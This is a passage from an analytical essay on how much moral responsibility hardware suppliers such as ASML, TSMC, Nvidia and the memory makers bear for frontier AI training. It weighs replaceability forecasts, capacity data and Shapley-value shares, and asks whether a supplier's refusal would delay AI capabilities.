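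Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, ran a version without a market. Some participants decided alone whether to take money and have one mouse killed. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one member chose the money. A significantly larger share of people chose to kill in the groups. Falk and Szech, in *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, found that people were more likely to choose to kill the less they thought their own decision mattered. Engl reanalysed the data from the groups of eight and found that people were also more likely to kill if they expected more of the others to do so.

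Memory makers with ample capacity are in a similar position to the members of these groups.

Group members did not necessarily feel less responsible. A member's refusal saves the eight mice only if the other seven also refuse. If each of them refuses with probability r, independently of the others, one person's refusal saves an average of 8 × r⁷ mice, which is less than the one mouse a person deciding alone can save whenever r is below about 0.74. So a member who expected more than about a quarter of the others to take the money could think that refusing would do less good than if they were deciding alone. They could take the money for that reason and still accept full responsibility for the deaths. The experiments show that people act differently when their refusal is less likely to matter, but not how they would divide the responsibility afterwards.

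*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people justify selfish choices by saying that someone else would make them anyway. It cautiously concludes that a clear social norm may limit the effect of this excuse. A 2017 version reported more definitely that participants did not use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could step in. People dispute whether frontier training is wrong at all, so suppliers face no clear norm against selling hardware for it. The excuse seems likely to have the most influence in such a situation.

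### What people's judgments can settle

These experiments can show which principles people follow, and that people given the same information follow different ones, but not which principle is right. Even if most people in a survey divided up a fixed total of responsibility, that would not refute the philosophers who call doing so a mistake. Gantman and colleagues warn against treating their participants' ratings as a guide to how people ought to assign blame. They mention Hannah Arendt's description of Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, as a thoughtless bureaucrat. In their view, she was challenging the intuition that people who carry out others' decisions are not morally responsible, rather than trying to excuse him.

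The judgments still matter to arguments that depend on them, such as the case for giving the surgeon more credit than the nurse, which begins with the claim that many people would do so. Wu and Gerstenberg's results support that claim, although a large minority of participants rated necessary contributors equally. Their results for gears are a more serious problem for the argument. If people think an irreplaceable gear is more responsible than one with three spares, their similar judgment about the surgeon may not be about moral responsibility. Blaming ASML more because it is hard to replace therefore requires a reason that does not apply equally to the gear, such as ASML's ability to understand what its machines make possible and refuse to sell them.

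## How replaceable each hardware stage is in practice

Weighting responsibility by replaceability requires an estimate of how replaceable each supplier is. Analysts don't publish such an estimate for any of the four stages, but they do publish how many firms supply each input, how long a substitute might take to build, what the components cost and how much of the capacity buyers have already taken. Which stage ranks as most replaceable depends on which of these measures one uses, as does the order of the rest.

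### How long it would take to replace ASML

Most of the evidence comes from China, which can't buy EUV machines and is trying to build its own. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast, written with the publication The Substrate, of when Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use for chips at 5 nm or better. This is a much harder test than printing a few working chips in a laboratory.

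The forecasters began with base rates, meaning how long the same task has taken before. Only ASML has ever completed it, so they used ASML's history in two ways:

- *Industry-level development.* An American-led consortium began commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC first used EUV for 5 nm production in 2020, 23 years later. If China's effort began in 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, adding 23 years gives 2038. If it began in earnest in 2021, the answer is 2044.
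- *Product-level development.* A Chinese prototype from 2025 resembles the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. From there it took 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production, which gives 2037 to 2039.

The two methods together put a commercial Chinese machine between 2037 and 2044.

This is the Shenzhen prototype described in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are consistent with the forecast, because a first working chip comes long before commercial production. ASML told Reuters that it had a working prototype in 2001 and the first commercial chips followed in 2019. If the Shenzhen project took the same 18 years, counted from 2025, its first commercial chips would come in 2043.

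Other estimates from 2026 mostly agree. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, analysts at the bank UBS compared patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China was about where ASML stood in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. They think a viable Chinese machine is unlikely within a decade. In The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, says the same about high-volume manufacturing, though he thinks a one-off demonstration is possible.

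In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as its main problems. The light source is only one part of an EUV lithography machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that Ahn is sceptical of such announcements. Ahn recalls that China claimed to have an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

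The chip analyst Dylan Patel was more optimistic, predicting in March that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. But the AI Futures Project points out that ASML's own tools could have been called "pre-commercial" at any time from 2006 to 2019.

Several of these forecasts measure China against the same company, ASML, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. China could be faster than ASML was, because it already knows that tin droplets work as the light source, whereas ASML first tried xenon, and it has help from former ASML engineers. AI systems could also speed up the research, though the forecasters call the size of this effect very uncertain. But Chinese firms have barely begun work on the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs, and one missing component can hold up the whole machine. TrendForce (2025) notes that the light source, optics, mask and exposure environment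 each took around ten years of work.

A more serious problem is that all these forecasts are about China. ASML's replaceability depends on what would happen if ASML refused to sell to anyone who supplied frontier training. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would need a new supplier too, and all three have invested in ASML before to keep EUV development going. A new firm outside China could hire ASML's engineers openly. It might also buy its optics from Zeiss, although ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them and has contracts forbidding such sales. A replacement would probably arrive earlier than China's, but forecasts about China are little help in estimating how much earlier.

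A substitute for ASML might not need EUV. Chinese fabs already make 7 nm AI chips with imported DUV machines, and China has started to build its own. Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, reports plans for five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project's base rates point to the mid-2030s, but that estimate is for machines that can make 7 nm chips on a large scale. On either forecast, China could replace ASML for weaker accelerators years before it could do so for the best ones.

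### Spare capacity at TSMC

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. The rest went into phones and other products. TSMC could therefore have made many more AI dies by making fewer phone chips, if there had been enough memory and packaging to go with them.

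This makes logic the least tight of the three components, but TSMC is still hard to replace because it has nearly all of the slack. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced fabrication and other firms do about 10 percent, while the four designers needed 12 percent. Even if Samsung, Intel and the rest had given up every other customer, they would have fallen slightly short. By the earlier test (whether the other suppliers' total output is less than the programme needs), TSMC was therefore necessary to produce the full number of that year's AI chips, though the other firms could have made half that number without it.

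That calculation favors TSMC's rivals by assuming that they could make large AI chips with TSMC's yields and that designers could move their chips to another factory's process without delay. Samsung's and Intel's 2 nm phone and laptop processors don't prove either assumption. Both companies would still need ASML's machines.

TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS packaging as well. Epoch AI puts packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. This nearly fivefold increase shows that tight capacity can loosen quickly when the existing supplier expands, but it is poor evidence of how quickly a different supplier could take over.

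### Substitutes for Nvidia

Google's TPUs are the best evidence that frontier developers can train models without Nvidia, since Google trains its own models on them, but they are weaker evidence that any customer could switch. Epoch AI treats Google and Amazon as the end users of their own chips, TPUs and Trainium respectively, because the companies make them mainly for internal use. A developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips might have to buy from AMD or rent computing power from Google or Amazon, which may be a competitor.

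All of these chips need the same scarce memory and packaging. Nvidia's rivals can't get enough of either to expand now, but if Nvidia stopped making accelerators, they could buy the supply it no longer used. The shortage therefore doesn't make Nvidia irreplaceable, though replacing it would take time. The fab makes an accelerator's logic about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships, so even a rival with a design in production and enough memory would need about four months. Adapting developers' software to another chip could take longer.

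### Memory that customers have already bought

SK Hynix said its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). In July its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected demand to exceed supply beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*).

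New factories won't help soon. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said in March that additional wafers take at least four to five years to secure, as reported in 3DTested's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. There are some quicker substitutes:

- Memory makers can use their wafers for HBM or for ordinary memory. Fortune (2026) notes that all three have already shifted capacity to HBM, which is more profitable, and that servers now account for 60 to 70 percent of memory demand. They could take still more from phones and computers, but that reserve is limited. Capacity can also move the other way. 권 cites an analysis by TrendForce that SK Hynix switched some production to ordinary memory in 2026 after delays with its HBM4.
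- Accelerators can use smaller stacks. Some customers are considering eight layers of memory instead of twelve, and the same number of layers then makes one and a half times as many stacks. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports SK Hynix's explanation that customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply.

SK Hynix has an interest in persuading customers that memory will stay scarce, and "sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that more than half of the company's 2027 and 2028 capacity is under long-term contract. It also reports that the company's stock had lost about half its value since mid-year because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If the investors are right, memory makers will have spare capacity again and become easier to replace, regardless of what they do.

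### Four measures, different rankings

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 percent to 15 and logic stayed at about 13 or 14. These estimates are rough, but even if every error had inflated memory's share, memory would still account for 54 percent of the cost at the end of 2025.

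This partly reflects scarcity. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a supplier whose rivals could easily take its orders would struggle to charge so much. But component costs leave out two of the four stages. The price of an EUV machine is included in what TSMC and the memory makers charge, and accelerator design isn't a component. Weighting responsibility by component cost would therefore assign none to ASML or Nvidia.

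| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to build or find a substitute | Share of component cost, end of 2025 | Tightness of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 1 for EUV | 2037–2044 for a commercial Chinese machine | No separate figure | No comparable figure |
| Fabrication: logic | 1 dominant, 2 others | Probably years; no good estimate | 13% | Four designers used about 12% in 2025 |
| Fabrication: packaging | 1 dominant | No good estimate | 15% | Four designers used over 90% in 2025 |
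| Accelerator design | 1 dominant (Nvidia), several smaller | At least four months, if parts are available | No separate figure | Depends on memory and packaging |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | Four to five years for new wafers | 63% | Four designers used over 90% in 2025; SK Hynix effectively sold out through 2029 |

Lithography is the hardest stage to replace if judged by the number of suppliers and the time a replacement would take. Memory is the hardest if judged by cost, and it ties with packaging if judged by how tight capacity is. Buyers can easily get more logic chips from TSMC but would struggle to get them from anyone else.

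Of these measures, the time needed to find a substitute is closest to replaceability as defined here, but the ranking still depends on the period chosen. Neither ASML nor SK Hynix could be fully replaced within one year. Within six years, SK Hynix probably could be, but ASML probably could not. Within twenty years, both probably could be. Anyone who weights shares of responsibility by replaceability has to choose one of these periods, and defenders of this approach haven't given a moral reason to prefer six years to one or twenty.

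### The seven suppliers when memory is sold out

The earlier seven-firm example assumed that any one of the three memory makers could supply the whole programme. On that assumption, the Shapley value gave the memory stage only 0.07 of the responsibility. Suppose instead that all three are sold out, that they make 60%, 25% and 15% of the memory, and that the amount of training is proportional to the memory available. The lithography company, the chipmaker and each of the two designers still have ample capacity.

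When memory makers are already selling everything they produce, the industry as a whole can't replace one that refuses to sell. If the largest refuses, its rivals can't make up its 60 units. A particular developer might still replace that supply by outbidding another customer for the rivals' memory, but then that customer goes without.

Additivity, the Shapley condition that lets us divide a case into separate parts, makes the shares easy to work out. We can treat the programme as three smaller ones, each using the output of one memory maker. Each part then has three monopolists (the memory maker, the lithography company and the chipmaker) and two interchangeable designers. The earlier calculation for this arrangement gave each monopolist 0.30 and each designer 0.05. The memory makers account for 60, 25 and 15 percent of the total, so they get 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and 0.30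 × 0.15 = 0.045. The lithography company and the chipmaker each get 0.30 of every part, and so 0.30 overall.

If the outcome is instead a single training run that needs all 100 units, each memory maker is necessary, however small its output. The five necessary firms each get 4/21, or 0.190, and each designer gets 1/42.

| Firm or stage | Any one memory maker is enough | Sold out, training proportional to memory | One run that needs all the memory |
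|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography company | 0.390 | 0.30 | 0.190 |
| Chipmaker | 0.390 | 0.30 | 0.190 |
| Each designer | 0.074 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Largest memory maker | 0.024 | 0.18 | 0.190 |
| Second memory maker | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
| Smallest memory maker | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.190 |
| Memory stage in total | 0.071 | 0.30 | 0.571 |

The capacities of 60, 25 and 15 are invented. Replacing them with the revenue shares EconoTimes reports for the second quarter of 2026, scaled to add up to 100, would change the middle column to about 0.15 for SK Hynix, 0.10 for Samsung and 0.05 for Micron. The memory stage's total would still be 0.30.

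The middle column fits the industry best in late 2026, though it probably overstates the memory makers' shares, because smaller stacks and wafers diverted from ordinary memory would replace part of what a refusing supplier withheld. Still, this column is much closer to the present market than the one in which any one maker is enough, and it removes most of the difference between the memory stage and ASML.

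The shares change even though the suppliers' conduct does not, as happened when rivals entered the market in the earlier example. The lithography company's share falls from 0.39 to 0.30, and the largest memory maker's rises more than sevenfold, only because customers have bought up the memory. These changes would reverse if demand collapsed.

### Preventing a capability or delaying it

These calculations treat the amount of frontier training as the outcome. People worried about the risk may care more about what the trained models can do. A developer might reach the same capability later with fewer or weaker chips, in which case even an irreplaceable supplier that refused to supply its hardware would only have delayed that capability.

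In late 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 chip-years, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months. Companies already own millions of comparable chips, so several developers could still carry out a run of that size if suppliers at all four stages stopped supplying tomorrow.

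Better algorithms could also make up for missing hardware. Suppose that losing a supplier leaves a developer with one-tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and that algorithmic progress multiplies what a given amount of computing can achieve by g each year. The developer then reaches the same capability after a delay of

log 10 / log g years.

The delay is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 3.3 years if g is 2. So a lithography company's refusal could delay a capability by only two or three years, even if replacing the company took more than ten.

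This assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace with less hardware. Kaplan's statement doesn't support that assumption, because he was describing how models improved at a company with plenty of hardware. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on accelerators. If the loss of hardware cut g to 1.5, the delay would be 5.7 years.

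The other statement is an estimate by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, he compared the benchmark scores of the best public closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The export controls are meant to keep the best accelerators out of China, so a gap this small might suggest that losing a supplier causes only a short delay.

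But Raschka compared models, not the chips used to train them. Benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether a Chinese developer used Huawei's accelerators, Nvidia chips bought before the controls tightened, or computing power rented abroad. In the last two cases, the developer depended on EUV machines as much as an American one does. It may also have learned from the closed models' outputs or published methods, which would not exist if nobody had had the hardware to develop them. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, although Amazon designs its own accelerators and isn't restricted by export controls. Access to hardware therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

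Both statements make it doubtful that losing one supplier would prevent a capability until that supplier was replaced. Neither can show how long the delay would be, because both describe a world where some developers had all four inputs. A closer test would be a developer that lost access to new accelerators, couldn't rent them elsewhere, and had no stronger models to learn from. Chinese developers don't meet those conditions.
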